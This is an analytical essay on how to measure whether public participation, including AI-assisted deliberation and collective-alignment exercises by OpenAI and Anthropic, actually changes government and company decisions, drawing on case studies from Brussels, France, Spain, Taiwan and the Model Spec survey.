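When AI did the task, interest fell by 0.30 points and expected quality by 0.29. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. The effect is quite small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations respectively, but the study was large enough to measure it precisely. Respondents were particularly reluctant to have AI summarise content, organise arguments and combine opinions, the tasks researchers tend to consider most promising for it. They did not mind AI fact-checkers any more than human ones.

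The penalty also varied a good deal with people's views of AI. For each point of perceived risk from AI, the drop in interest grew by 0.13 points. The drop would be about 0.56 for someone two points more worried than average and almost zero for someone two points less worried. People who believed that AI could develop a personality or a sense of morals were also less put off, so willingness to join is hardly a judgement of how well the software works.

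The descriptions covered who would moderate and summarise but not what officials would do with the result, so people's willingness to take part is not a judgement of how much influence they would have. A person might refuse to join an AI-run consultation that could have changed a decision, yet happily attend a human-run one with no chance of doing so.

However, the penalty can distort a satisfaction survey by changing who answers it. Suppose half of a town's 10,000 adults are comfortable with AI and half distrust it. If 10% of the first group and 5% of the second take part, the consultation gets 500 people who are comfortable with AI and 250 who distrust it. If 80% of the participants from the first group and 40% from the second are satisfied, the survey will show 67% satisfaction, compared with 60% if turnout had been equal. More seriously, the people who stayed away contributed nothing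 to the synthesis, so their views had less chance of affecting the decision. An organiser should at least ask some of the people who declined why.

These respondents were reacting to descriptions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that this may explain why their results look less favourable than those for the Habermas Machine, whose participants had used it. Like the German respondents, people deciding whether to accept an invitation usually have only a description to go on, so the penalty matters for recruitment even if it fades with experience. The penalty may also have changed since the February 2025 survey, as more people have become used to AI.

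### When acceptance is worth having

Political scientists call it losers' consent when people accept a decision they opposed. This is not consent in the strict sense used earlier, because the losers have no power to refuse. Democracies depend on this acceptance. A town that can afford only one bus route will disappoint somebody. If the losing side treated every defeat as a fraud, a council that listened carefully would get no more cooperation than one that had ignored everyone, and councillors would have less reason to listen.

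On this view, a tool that helps losers accept a fair decision is valuable even if it gives them no more influence. Participants who saw the visualisation also had more respect for people who disagreed with them, were more likely to see them as rational, and reported learning much more about the topics. A resident who loses the argument over route A may well be glad to have heard from the night-shift nurse who needs it.

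The same tool would make participants feel heard even if the council had already fixed the result. Discontent is one of the few things that make an unresponsive body change course. People who feel ignored complain, campaign and occasionally go to court, as Ellen Clifford did over the benefits consultation. If software makes them feel heard and changes nothing else, officials face less pressure to correct a bad decision, and participants have less reason to look for the contract or draft budget that would have shown the decision was already made. The abstract of *How voice shapes reactions to impartial decision makers* presents this effect as a practical opportunity, noting that participation can be used "to guide people's actions after decisions have been made". A manager could read that as advice on treating staff well or on keeping them quiet.

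Buying decisions could make this worse. Suppose one supplier's tool raises satisfaction scores sharply but doesn't affect what reaches the planners, while another gets residents' objections to the planners in time to redraw the route but leaves satisfaction unchanged. A council that compares the two on participant feedback will choose the first, even if no one means to mislead residents.

Participants' acceptance of a decision is worth having if they would still accept it after learning fully how it was made. The second bus council could tell residents that it weighed their views against cost, and that strong support for B would have made B more likely. Many of those who lost could still think this fair. The council with the swimming pool could not expect that reaction if it published the date of its contract.

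An organiser can use an ordinary satisfaction survey to test whether participants' satisfaction depends on not knowing how the decision was made. Once the decision was public, it would survey all the participants, but first give a randomly chosen half a one-page account of who decided, when they decided, which options were still open during the consultation and who read the responses. If the informed half were much less satisfied, the other half's high scores would have depended on not knowing these facts. Someone independent should write the account, because an organiser with something to hide, such as a contract it had already signed, would be tempted to leave it out.

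Participants in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues asked for much the same information. They wanted to see who had voted and how, and to be able to revise proposals. They also wanted reasons, and one objected that "because the majority of people supported this" was not a reason, since it left out whether the policy would be good for business.

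## Measuring what participation changed

To find out what participants changed, an evaluator has to compare records of what the commissioning body planned, what participants proposed and what the body then did. Most researchers compare only the last two. They measure uptake, the full or partial adoption of participants' proposals in the final decision. Pfeffer's (2026) dissertation on citizens' assemblies about climate change, *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, cites a review in which 105 of 131 studies of mini-publics measured impact by matching proposals to later policy documents.

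### Counting adopted proposals

One of the most encouraging counts comes from the OECD, which reported in 2020 that in 76% of 55 deliberative processes, the authority implemented more than half of the recommendations. Pfeffer quotes another researcher, Hendriks, who warns that such "astonishing success rates" should make readers ask what exactly is being counted. The OECD's figure is evidence that authorities often do what participants recommend, but it doesn't measure how often they would have done so anyway. An authority that adopted 11 of 20 recommendations would count as a success even if all 11 were already in its plans.

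A government can report taking up far more recommendations than actually changed its decisions. In 2022 a climate assembly of 100 Berlin residents made 47 recommendations, and the city government later said it had taken up 43 of them fully or partly. Pfeffer and eight co-authors found evidence that only two had changed a decision.

Counting accepted proposals also favours modest ones. Suppose one panel asks for 20 things a council already plans to do and gets 18, while another asks for 20 things the council has never considered and gets five. The first panel scores 90% and the second 25%, although the second probably changed more. An organiser who wants a good score can steer participants towards modest requests.

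### The sequential impact matrix

The political scientists Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts devised a method that adds the missing comparison. Their sequential impact matrix sorts each proposal by how it relates to what policymakers wanted before the process began:

| Type of influence | Policymakers' earlier position | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | They favour an idea | Propose the same idea |
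| Enriching | They favour an idea | Propose it with small additions |
| Innovating | They have no stated position | Propose something new |
| Shifting | They favour one course | Propose a radically different one |
| Inhibiting | They plan something | Persuade them to abandon it, for example by leaving it out of their proposals |

The evaluator then records whether the final policy contains the proposal in full, in part or not at all. The category names are a little misleading, because a proposal can fall under "continuous influence" without having influenced anything.

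In *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, Vrydagh (2022) tested the matrix on a panel of 40 Brussels residents who met for four days in 2017 and produced 74 ideas about transport. The regional government was preparing a ten-year mobility plan and approved a first version in April 2019. Vrydagh took the politicians' earlier position from the government's 2014 coalition agreement and the election programme of the mobility minister's party.

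| Politicians' earlier position | Ideas | Adopted in full | Adopted in part | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already favoured the idea | 31 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Favoured a version without the panel's additions | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| No stated position | 30 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Total | 74 | 32 | 16 | 26 |

By a simple count, the government adopted 48 of the panel's 74 ideas (65%). But the politicians already favoured 26 of those 48, which leaves 22 (30% of all the ideas) where the panel might have added something to the plan. The government fully adopted 65% of the ideas that the politicians already favoured and 23% of those on which they had stated no position. None of the ideas conflicted with what the politicians wanted.

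Vrydagh then interviewed seven people who had organised the panel or handled its results. Their answers suggested that the panel had less influence in some respects and more in others. The policymakers could not remember learning any new ideas from the panel. They were transport specialists who had never published their own agenda, so an idea missing from the minister's party programme could easily have been in their drafts already. The true number of additions is therefore probably well below 22.

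However, the panel may have helped the plan to pass. Transport was contentious in Brussels, and several parties believed that most residents opposed restrictions on cars. According to a member of the minister's staff, the minister could cite the panel to tell those parties they were wrong. Vrydagh thinks policymakers would probably not have dared to propose such an ambitious plan if the panel had favoured the status quo. If so, the panel influenced the most important choice, whether to propose an ambitious plan, mainly through ideas the government already liked.

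The evidence for this is moderate because it comes from people who wanted the plan and welcomed the support (one called the panel's resolution a "godsend"), and the minister's staff member also credited a wider change in public opinion. The evidence does show that officials can use a panel to legitimise a plan they have already written and still be open to the panel's influence, provided that an unfavourable answer would have put the plan at risk.

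The number of matching ideas rose from 48 in the first version of the plan to 55 in the final one in 2020, but the interviewees doubted that the panel had much effect at that stage, when negotiations were about technical details. The increase was misleading because the final plan had a longer section explaining the motives behind it, so there was more text for the panel's ideas to match.

Some effects of participation never appear in a list of proposals. *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and Van der Does, 2020) distinguishes between three things researchers look for: whether decisions match the proposals, whether policymakers considered them, and whether the structure of government changed. The third happened in Brussels, where the parliament was pleased with the panel and two years later created committees in which randomly selected residents deliberate with elected members.

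### An example with 20 proposals

Suppose a council consults residents about its town centre, and they make 20 proposals:

| Outcome | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Adopted, and already council policy | 9 |
| Adopted, and not previously council policy | 3 |
| Rejected with reasons | 2 |
| Rejected without reasons | 6 |

The council announces that it has adopted 12 of the 20 proposals (60%), but residents may have influenced the adoption of at most three of the 20 (15%). This assumes that "already council policy" means the council had voted for the other nine and secured the funding. If councillors merely liked the idea of a new market hall and worried about the cost, residents' support might have persuaded them to approve it, as it may have done in Brussels. The market hall would then also count as a proposal that residents may have influenced.

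The evaluator next estimates how likely the council was to adopt each of the three proposals anyway. Perhaps it had an 80% chance of extending the library's hours, because both main parties had promised to. It might have had a 50% chance of adding a pedestrian crossing, which the police had also requested, and a 10% chance of opening a tool-lending workshop, which nobody had suggested before. The expected number of proposals that the council adopted because of residents is then 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.6, or 8% of the 20. These probabilities are rough judgements, but publishing them lets other people dispute them.

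The two rejections with reasons don't count toward this total, though they are some evidence that the council considered those proposals. The council may have considered the other six just as carefully, but residents cannot tell.

Now suppose the council had also planned a multi-storey car park, but dropped it after many residents objected in their comments. None of the 20 proposals mentioned the car park, so the count is still 12 out of 20. But the evaluator's conclusion should change from "residents added one or two small things" to "residents may have stopped a major project".

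The evaluator should check whether the council had another reason to drop the car park. If the builder had doubled its price the week before, residents might deserve little of the credit. The dates of budgets and minutes would help to settle this, as with any claim that officials responded to objections. The evaluator should report the car park separately, because adding it to the 1.6 would treat it as equal to the tool-lending workshop.

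### What predicted adoption in Spain

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examines 571 proposals from 39 local processes that took place in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid between 2007 and 2011. When the researchers checked in 2014, local authorities had fully implemented 35% of the proposals. The rest were split about evenly between proposals that authorities had changed or partly implemented and those they had rejected or abandoned.

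The researchers estimated how each feature of a proposal affected its chances, holding the others constant:

| Feature | Chance of full implementation with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full support from the governing party and the responsible officials | 46% | 17% |
| A challenge to the authority's existing practice | 26% | 42% |
| Origin in participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |

Authorities were also more likely to implement proposals that were cheap, had outside funding, or came from processes with facilitators, outside consultants and good information. The municipality's size, wealth and experience with participation had no clear effect.

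In participatory budgeting, residents decide how to spend a fixed sum of public money. Font and colleagues suggest that this process does better because the authority has already set the money aside, and because participants often help oversee the work afterwards.

These results are good evidence that authorities choose the proposals that suit them, but they do not measure participants' influence. Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith (2016) state in their methods article, *Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes*, that they do not claim authorities adopted the policies because of participation. The later article adds that authorities would probably have carried out many of the successful proposals without any participation.

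The 17% in the first row covers proposals that succeeded without full support inside the authority. It seems the most promising place to find influence, but it includes proposals with lukewarm support as well as those that officials opposed. The researchers also relied heavily on information from local authority staff years after the event, and an official may remember a project that went ahead as one that everybody had wanted. The sample probably also left out some of the worst processes because nobody had documented them.

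### The French climate convention

President Macron's government set up the Citizens' Convention on Climate in 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. Its 150 randomly selected members met for seven sessions, and Macron promised to pass their proposals to parliament or a referendum "without filter".

Any count of the convention's successes depends heavily on how it treats diluted proposals. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The government reduced the limit to two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. The proposal would count as a success if any related measure qualified, but not if the government had to adopt it as written. Neither method would establish whether France would have restricted these flights without the convention.

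Pfeffer and co-authors tried to answer that question for 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies. They first checked whether each recommendation went beyond existing policy, then whether policy had later moved towards it. If it had, they asked what would have happened without the assembly, using 410 documents and the testimony of 76 people, many of them officials who had worked on the policies. They compared how probable the evidence would be if the recommendation had made a difference with how probable it would be if it hadn't. They gave very little weight to a government's own statement that its policy matched a recommendation.

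They found that 48 of the French recommendations, or 33%, had changed a decision, compared with two in Berlin, one in Austria, and none in Germany, Scotland or the UK. For 62 recommendations across the six assemblies, the evidence was too limited or contradictory to tell.

Only eight recommendations in the study introduced an idea that policymakers had not seriously considered. More often, a recommendation added something substantial to an existing plan or gave the plan momentum (29 cases of each, with some overlap). For example, the French convention's proposal to limit building on undeveloped land led to a law that requires France to halve the rate at which it builds on such land and bring the net rate to zero by 2050. An expert told the researchers that this had been a battle between ministries, long since lost, until the convention took it up. An evaluator who dismissed every old idea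 as "already planned" would have missed the convention's influence.

The figure of 48 could be too high or too low. Officials who already wanted these laws may have been happy to credit citizens with them. But the researchers recorded no impact when a policy changed in line with a recommendation without further evidence of a link, so they may have missed some real influence. They measured decisions and did not check whether the government carried them out.

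Their question also differs slightly from the test of genuine influence, which is what would have happened if participants had said something different. A convention might strengthen an environment ministry just by putting climate change in the news, whatever its members recommended. News coverage alone seems unlikely to explain most of the French results, because the government drafted a law from the members' proposals.

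Pfeffer attributes the French result mainly to Macron's promise and the public pressure that followed when the government weakened the proposals. Scotland's assembly was carefully designed but had no effect the researchers could detect. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because only one of the six cases was a clear success. The French public came to see the convention as a failure, although it had far more effect than the other five assemblies.

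### What to record in advance

In the Spanish study, only 11 of the 39 processes had a final report that the researchers could use as their main list of proposals. For one process they had to reconstruct the list from interviews, and they dropped a fortieth because it had left no records. Better records allow stronger conclusions. Pfeffer describes a 1982 study by Rosener of 1,816 public hearings, in which agency staff had recorded a recommendation for each case. Rosener could therefore show that what citizens said affected approval rates independently of what staff had recommended. This average effect doesn't identify which decisions citizens changed.

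The commissioning body's prior position is the most important thing to record. Before anyone contributes, the body should sign and date a statement of what it would do about each main choice if nobody responded, and how sure it is ("we expect to build the car park, and put the chance at 80%"). The statement should include officials' working drafts as well as politicians' promises, since Vrydagh had only the politicians' documents and could not tell which ideas were new. It should also list plans the body doesn't expect participants to mention, or nobody will notice if one is dropped.

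Five other things need to be settled or started before the consultation opens:

- A numbering system for proposals, so that each keeps its original wording and date through every later version.
- A log of changes to the draft policy, with the name of the person who made each change and the reason.
- A list of other pressures on the decision, such as lobbying, court cases and budget cuts, which somebody updates as they arise.
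- The rules for counting. These should define partial adoption and set a date for checking decisions and a later one for checking whether the body carried them out.
- The names of the officials to interview, and a date soon after the decision. Vrydagh's interviews took place in 2021, more than three years after the panel met, partly because of the pandemic.

A body could cheat by recording a false position. For example, it could say it opposes a cycle lane it has already budgeted for, then "give in" to residents. This is a realistic worry because ministers in the UK benefits consultation had prepared a concession in advance. An independent auditor should therefore keep copies of the body's drafts and budgets from the same date and check the recorded position against them.

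### Using AI to trace proposals

Under Weinberg's proposal, AI would match recommendations with later decisions, record how officials weighed or discarded each contribution, and produce public dashboards to explain the results. Weinberg does not report any test of the proposal.

AI is well suited to the matching. Pfeffer's team needed two people to code every recommendation, and used AI only for translation. A language model could search thousands of pages of minutes, budgets and draft laws and point an auditor to the relevant passages. It would be most useful for documents that predate the consultation, because searching them is tedious and most researchers skip it.

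Matching proposals to final policies is the weakest part of the existing research, and software that only compared the two would produce the same misleading count faster. AI also can't recover how officials weighed a contribution if they never wrote it down, so a log of changes has to exist first. A model asked to explain a decision from public documents will probably give a plausible account based on the reasons the government chose to publish.

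Before relying on such a tool, an auditor could test it on the Berlin assembly, because Pfeffer's team recorded a verdict and an explanation for each recommendation. If the tool attributed about 43 changes to the assembly, it would be reproducing the government's claim.

AI would also make a useful comparison practical. The auditor could mix the 20 proposals from the town-centre consultation with 20 that residents of a similar town had made about their own centre, and have the tool check which ones match the council's final plan. Suppose 12 of the local proposals match, and eight of the borrowed ones. The council never received the borrowed proposals, so roughly eight local matches could be expected even if residents had no influence, and about four might be due to them. The borrowed proposals would have to be about as ambitious as the local ones, and the auditor would still have to interview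 officials to find out which matches, if any, residents had caused.

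## Government and company deployments judged by the test

An evaluator can ask four questions about any consultation that used an AI deliberation tool. Was the decision still open? What power did the commissioning body promise participants? Did the synthesis represent their views? What changed because of what they said? Governments and AI companies have documented some deployments much better than others, so some answers are much more certain.

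### vTaiwan and Uber

In December 2014 a Taiwanese minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked volunteers at a hackathon to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. They built vTaiwan, where citizens, experts, officials and interested parties together make recommendations for national legislation, according to Participedia, a database of participation projects. In 2015 participants used it to discuss UberX, Uber's service in which drivers carry passengers in private cars.

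About 3,000 people responded to statements in Polis. Shareable, an online magazine, reports that the few points of consensus helped set the agenda for a live-streamed public meeting on 27 August 2015. Audrey Tang, who helped moderate the meeting and later became Taiwan's digital minister, said 1,875 people attended, most of them presumably online. The attendees included people from Uber, the ministries, Taipei's largest taxi company and a taxi drivers' association.

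The decision seems to have been at least partly open, because the transport ministry did not send its draft taxi reform to the cabinet until December. But the ministry had already started work on the subject. At the August meeting, an academic from Central Police University mentioned running a taxi project for the ministry's research institute that covered Uber (transcript on archive.tw, 2015). Any drafts from that project would help show what the ministry intended before it heard from the public.

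On the Polis page, vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers promised participants only that they would ask the transport ministry to respond and then decide whether to open the next stage of discussion. The ministry did not commit on that page to adopting anything, which puts the process at L1 on the Democracy Levels scale.

Polis clearly recorded at least one important disagreement. Uber's own analysis of the results found that 81% of people who had used its service agreed with a statement about safety, compared with 34% of those who had not. A summary of only the points of consensus would have hidden this split. But Uber attributed the non-users' doubts partly to misunderstanding and concluded that it needed to promote its safety features more. A regulator could have taken the same figures as a reason for stricter checks on drivers, so even when a synthesis preserves a disagreement, the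 response depends on who interprets it.

According to Shareable, Uber agreed at the August meeting to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators. It also agreed to review its liability insurance with the transport minister. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that the ministry then drafted a reform to create a class of reserved taxis, which could be any colour and would not need a lit roof sign. In a later conversation on archive.tw, Tang describes what seems to be the same category, "e-taxis", as a result of the 2015 consultation. E-taxi drivers need a taxi licence, and can charge more than the meter when demand is high but never less.

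Tang's testimony and the timing are decent evidence of influence. However, Tang had helped run the process, and the ministry told the newspaper that it had prepared the draft after analysing similar laws in Malaysia and Singapore. Both accounts could be true if the consultation persuaded officials to allow app-based services and they modelled the draft on the foreign laws.

Later events suggest a limit to what participants could have changed. In 2017 Uber restarted in Taiwan by working with car rental companies, which kept its drivers outside the taxi system. In February 2019 the ministry proposed to close this route by making rental cars charge by the hour or day and return to the garage after each trip. About 5,000 Uber drivers protested in Taipei that April, according to a critical commentary in the Taipei Times (2019). In *Service Continues*, Uber, an interested party, complains that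 the ministry excluded drivers, rental companies, consumers and Uber itself from its consultation. After several months of talks, Uber agreed to work with taxi fleets under the government's Multi Purpose Taxi scheme.

This arrangement closely resembles what Uber agreed to encourage in 2015, which was for its drivers to be licensed as taxi drivers. But the immediate cause was a rule that the ministry proposed more than three years later, in a separate process, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that vTaiwan succeeded. It seems doubtful that the ministry would have let private cars carry passengers freely if most participants in 2015 had asked for that.

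So participants probably had some influence over the form of the new taxi category, and much less over whether Uber's drivers would eventually have to join it. Without the ministry's earlier drafts, we can be only moderately confident that participants influenced the category.

### What happened to vTaiwan afterwards

Claims that vTaiwan succeeded often rely on counts. According to The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, vTaiwan enabled more than 200,000 people to take part in crafting 26 pieces of national legislation. Participedia puts the number of issues at 30. These figures measure how often the government used the process, but a bill could go through vTaiwan without any change to its text.

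Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped to create vTaiwan, told an interviewer that the platform had not contributed to any major decision since 2018. He said this was because the government has no duty to adopt its recommendations, so "legislators don't take it seriously". Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* also lists the lack of any requirement for the government to respond among vTaiwan's problems, along with its narrow focus, the amount of volunteer work it needed, and a fall in participation when the pandemic stopped face-to-face meetings. A case study by the group People Powered, quoted in the online notes *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025), describes vTaiwan as now run entirely by volunteers, without direct government support.

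This decline illustrates the insecurity that Pettit worries about, since vTaiwan's influence lasted only as long as ministers wanted to listen.

The method spread inside the government. In a January 2020 conversation on archive.tw, Tang said that an internal network inspired by vTaiwan had processed 60 cases, about two a month, with mostly career civil servants as facilitators. Beth Noveck, an American scholar of digital government, asked what "processed" meant. Tang's immediate answer described the procedure the cases had gone through, not any decisions they had changed. Civil servants are better placed than volunteers to get a rule changed, but also to keep awkward questions off the agenda. The number of cases doesn't show which happened more often.

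### Engaged California and Fort Collins

Engaged California is a government programme that collects residents' views online, and its first subject was how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Weinberg cites rebuilding as the kind of complex topic where only AI can sort the public's answers at scale. Weinberg also reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long written responses about a disputed land-use issue, and says this would previously have been impossible for a local government.

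Both examples concern the synthesis. Reading 4,000 long answers is a gain for a city that would otherwise have read a sample or asked only multiple-choice questions. But Weinberg uses these cases to show what the tools can process, and does not identify a decision that residents changed in either place.

The fires also make influence hard to measure, as in the earlier flood example, because officials who have seen the damage may speed up building permits without reading any responses. More surprising requests would make a better test. If residents of one canyon asked to rebuild together on a different site, an option missing from every earlier plan, and officials then paid for a study of it, that decision would be hard to explain without the consultation.

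Responsibility for rebuilding is also often split between levels of government. A state programme can promise that the state will respond, but if a resident asks to change a local building code, the city or county must have agreed to consider the request. An evaluator should match each main theme in the synthesis to a body with the power to act on it, then check what that body promised.

Fort Collins residents were divided on the issue, so almost any decision would have matched what some of them wanted. To show that participants influenced the outcome, the city would need to identify which arguments led it to change its plans and when.

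Neither case supports a verdict on influence in either direction. The size of the consultation shouldn't raise anyone's estimate much.

### OpenAI's public survey about its rules

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts that a user might send to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices.

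OpenAI selected the prompts in advance. According to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, the prompts covered principles in the February 2025 Model Spec on which people could reasonably disagree, such as when to express uncertainty and whether to write erotica. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, but they could not raise a new subject, such as whether OpenAI should release a particular model.

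The company also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules high in its hierarchy, "especially at the platform-level". In the February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rules on political manipulation and erotica were both at platform level. Political and sexual content were among the subjects where participants' preferences differed most from the existing rules, so participants had the least power over some of the rules they most wanted to change.

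### Why 80% agreement is not influence

OpenAI had one of its own reasoning models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the rules in the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI did not ask participants to comment on the Model Spec itself.

The rules existed before the survey, so participants' answers could not have shaped them to produce the match. If participants had ranked the answers very differently, the figure might have been 55%, but the rules would have been the same. In the formula D = f(X, C), the existing rules are part of C. The 80% figure compares X with C and doesn't involve any decision, so it cannot measure participants' influence over one.

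High agreement leaves less room for influence. The company has no reason to change a rule that participants already like, so only their disagreements could lead to a change. Participants who like a rule get what they want without affecting the outcome, as Luxembourg did when it voted with the majority.

The figure is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, and acknowledges that this probably affects how it interprets the Spec. The model may therefore agree with people partly because it has learned what people tend to like, whatever the rules require. To check this, OpenAI could give the model a blank Spec, or one with several rules reversed, and see how far the agreement falls. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be almost no evidence that people agree with the rules.

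### From rankings to proposals

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the ranking model's results closer to participants'. In the other, a researcher reviewed the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed.

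In both methods, the proposals depended on what participants said, because different rankings would have produced different disagreements to work on. But rare views had little chance of affecting them. OpenAI concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd, and in the data Hitzig and colleagues released, an average of only about 17 people responded to each prompt. If 2% of participants held a particular view, about 71% of the prompts would have had no respondent who held it.

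OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and lists this as a limitation. It could have shown the proposed rules to the 685 original participants who came back to rank new answers for the follow-up by Hitzig and colleagues. This would not have been hard, since OpenAI had already run pilot studies in which people reviewed proposed rules.

To its credit, the company has released the survey data, so an outsider could reverse the rankings on one subject, run a similar automated method on the altered data, and see whether it produced the opposite proposal.

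### Which rules changed

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both summarize OpenAI's announcement, and they describe the same adopted change and the same two proposals that OpenAI declined or postponed. The last column shows what OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contained by 27 October.

| Proposal | OpenAI's response in August | Rules in October |
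|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its subject | Adopted | Contain the new wording |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale | Still forbid it |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed, to work on safeguards | Still forbid it in most contexts, while OpenAI explores how to allow it |

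The adopted change is small. The February rules allowed "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a particular politician. The October rules allow political content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the topic. Both versions give a persuasive speech for an election candidate as an example of a request that a model should accept. The change seems to be what OpenAI calls a clarification, meaning that participants wanted something that its principles already supported but its wording had left in doubt.

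A clarification can still matter if models had been refusing requests that the rule was meant to allow. To find out, someone would have to send the same political requests to models trained before and after the change.

Other differences between the two versions are harder to attribute to the survey. When a user asks for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities, the model declines in the February example, while in October it also offers to draft a less targeted letter. But the October examples about song lyrics and bombs have become more helpful in the same way, so OpenAI probably changed its general approach to refusals. In another October example, the model agrees to criticise conversion therapy, with a note that pseudo-scientific practices can be critiqued. Critiques of pseudoscience were another subject of disagreement in the survey, so the survey may have led to this example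 too, though a shared topic is weak evidence.

Participants seem to have had no influence over OpenAI's ban on tailored political content. Many of them wanted to relax it, but OpenAI kept it, as it would have done if they had supported it. The company had a good reason, since people judging one answer at a time have little cause to think about a campaign that sends a different message to every voter. OpenAI also explained its refusal, which many governments fail to do.

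The proposal on erotica could mislead anyone who counts matches between requests and decisions. A large share of participants supported it, and OpenAI announced that it would go ahead about seven weeks after postponing it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how the chief executive defended the announcement against public criticism. But OpenAI had already said in its February rules that it was exploring how to allow erotica because users and developers had asked for it. In Vrydagh's impact matrix, this is a case where participants proposed something the decision-maker already favoured. Since the company defended the plan when other people objected, opposition in the survey might not have stopped it either.

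The survey therefore probably influenced the wording of at least one rule. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because OpenAI says it made the change in response to participants, and anyone can compare the two texts. The main reason for doubt is that reviewers also considered other changes the company was already planning.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents collective alignment as one way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". The post also says that staff from across the company approve the final changes, that public feedback is one of several inputs, and that a model's behaviour can lag behind the written rules. The exercise led to one clarified rule, which is a useful result for a first attempt but falls far short of human control over how AI is used.

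### Anthropic's public constitution and Meta's forums

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI. According to Ovadya and colleagues, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, altered the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles to train a model that it deployed.

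Participants had a lot of influence over the research model's instructions, because different principles would have given Anthropic different text to train it on. They had more influence than participants in OpenAI's survey, who ranked answers while the company wrote the rules. But a research model affects few people. For the deployed model, Anthropic decided how many clauses to use and which ones.

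A company that can choose one clause from a list of public suggestions will probably find one that it likes. To judge whether participants influenced the deployed model, an evaluator would need Anthropic's own principles from just before the project. If those principles already included an equivalent clause, the public's version added little. If they did not, participants probably did contribute something new, and one new clause in a widely used product could affect more people than a full set of principles in a research model. Some influence on the deployed model seems likely, but confidence should be low without that comparison.

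Even a new clause might not change how a model behaves. Anthropic could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the clause and one without, and comparing the answers the clause was meant to change. This would be expensive with large models, but small ones might be enough to show whether the clause had any effect.

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, also name Meta's Community Forums as an early step towards democratic AI. The forums inform Meta's decisions but don't bind the company, so they too are at L1. To show that participants had influence, Meta would have to identify a decision that a forum changed. Holding a forum is not evidence of influence, so there is no basis for a verdict.

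### The deployments compared

| Deployment | Was the decision open? | Power promised | Did the synthesis carry the views? | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber | Probably, in part | A request to the ministry to respond | It recorded the split over safety | A new taxi category and some promises from Uber | Probably some influence over the category (moderate confidence) |
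| Engaged California on the fires | Not established | Not established | AI sorted the responses, but accuracy is not established | Not established | No verdict |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Wording was open, but the main limits on content mostly were not | Input to an internal review | Partly, and participants never checked the proposals | The wording of at least one rule | Small influence (fairly high confidence) |
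| Collective Constitutional AI | Yes for the research model, unclear for the deployed one | Input only | Mostly, with slight changes to the principles | The research model's principles and one clause for a deployed model | Large influence over the research model's principles (high confidence), perhaps a little over the deployed model (low confidence) |
| Meta's Community Forums | Not established | Input only | Not established | Not established | No verdict |

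None of these bodies is known to have given participants a binding say over a public policy or a commercial product. Where participants probably made a difference, they mostly affected how an organisation did something it was already inclined to do. Taiwan's transport ministry was already working on taxi reform, and OpenAI already allowed political persuasion aimed at a general audience. The European Commission's panel on virtual worlds fits the same pattern if its toolbox came from participants.

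Limited influence of this kind can be worth having. A driver who can join a new taxi category and charge more in the rain benefits, even if the public had no say in whether Uber should be a taxi company.

Most of the evidence also comes from people or companies with an interest in the result. Tang helped to run the Uber consultation, Uber analysed a survey about itself, and OpenAI reported on its own project. Their accounts may all be accurate, but each had reasons to emphasise what went well. Statements that go against the speaker's own interest are more persuasive, such as OpenAI's admission that it never checked its proposals with participants, or Hsu's admission that legislators don't take vTaiwan seriously.

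Public attention to a case is a poor guide to how well anyone can judge it. After a decade of coverage, vTaiwan's effect on the taxi rules is still uncertain. Anyone can compare OpenAI's rules from before and after its survey in about an hour, because OpenAI publishes dated versions. If Taiwan's transport ministry released its taxi drafts from the first half of 2015, they would do more to settle the Uber case than any further analysis of the votes.
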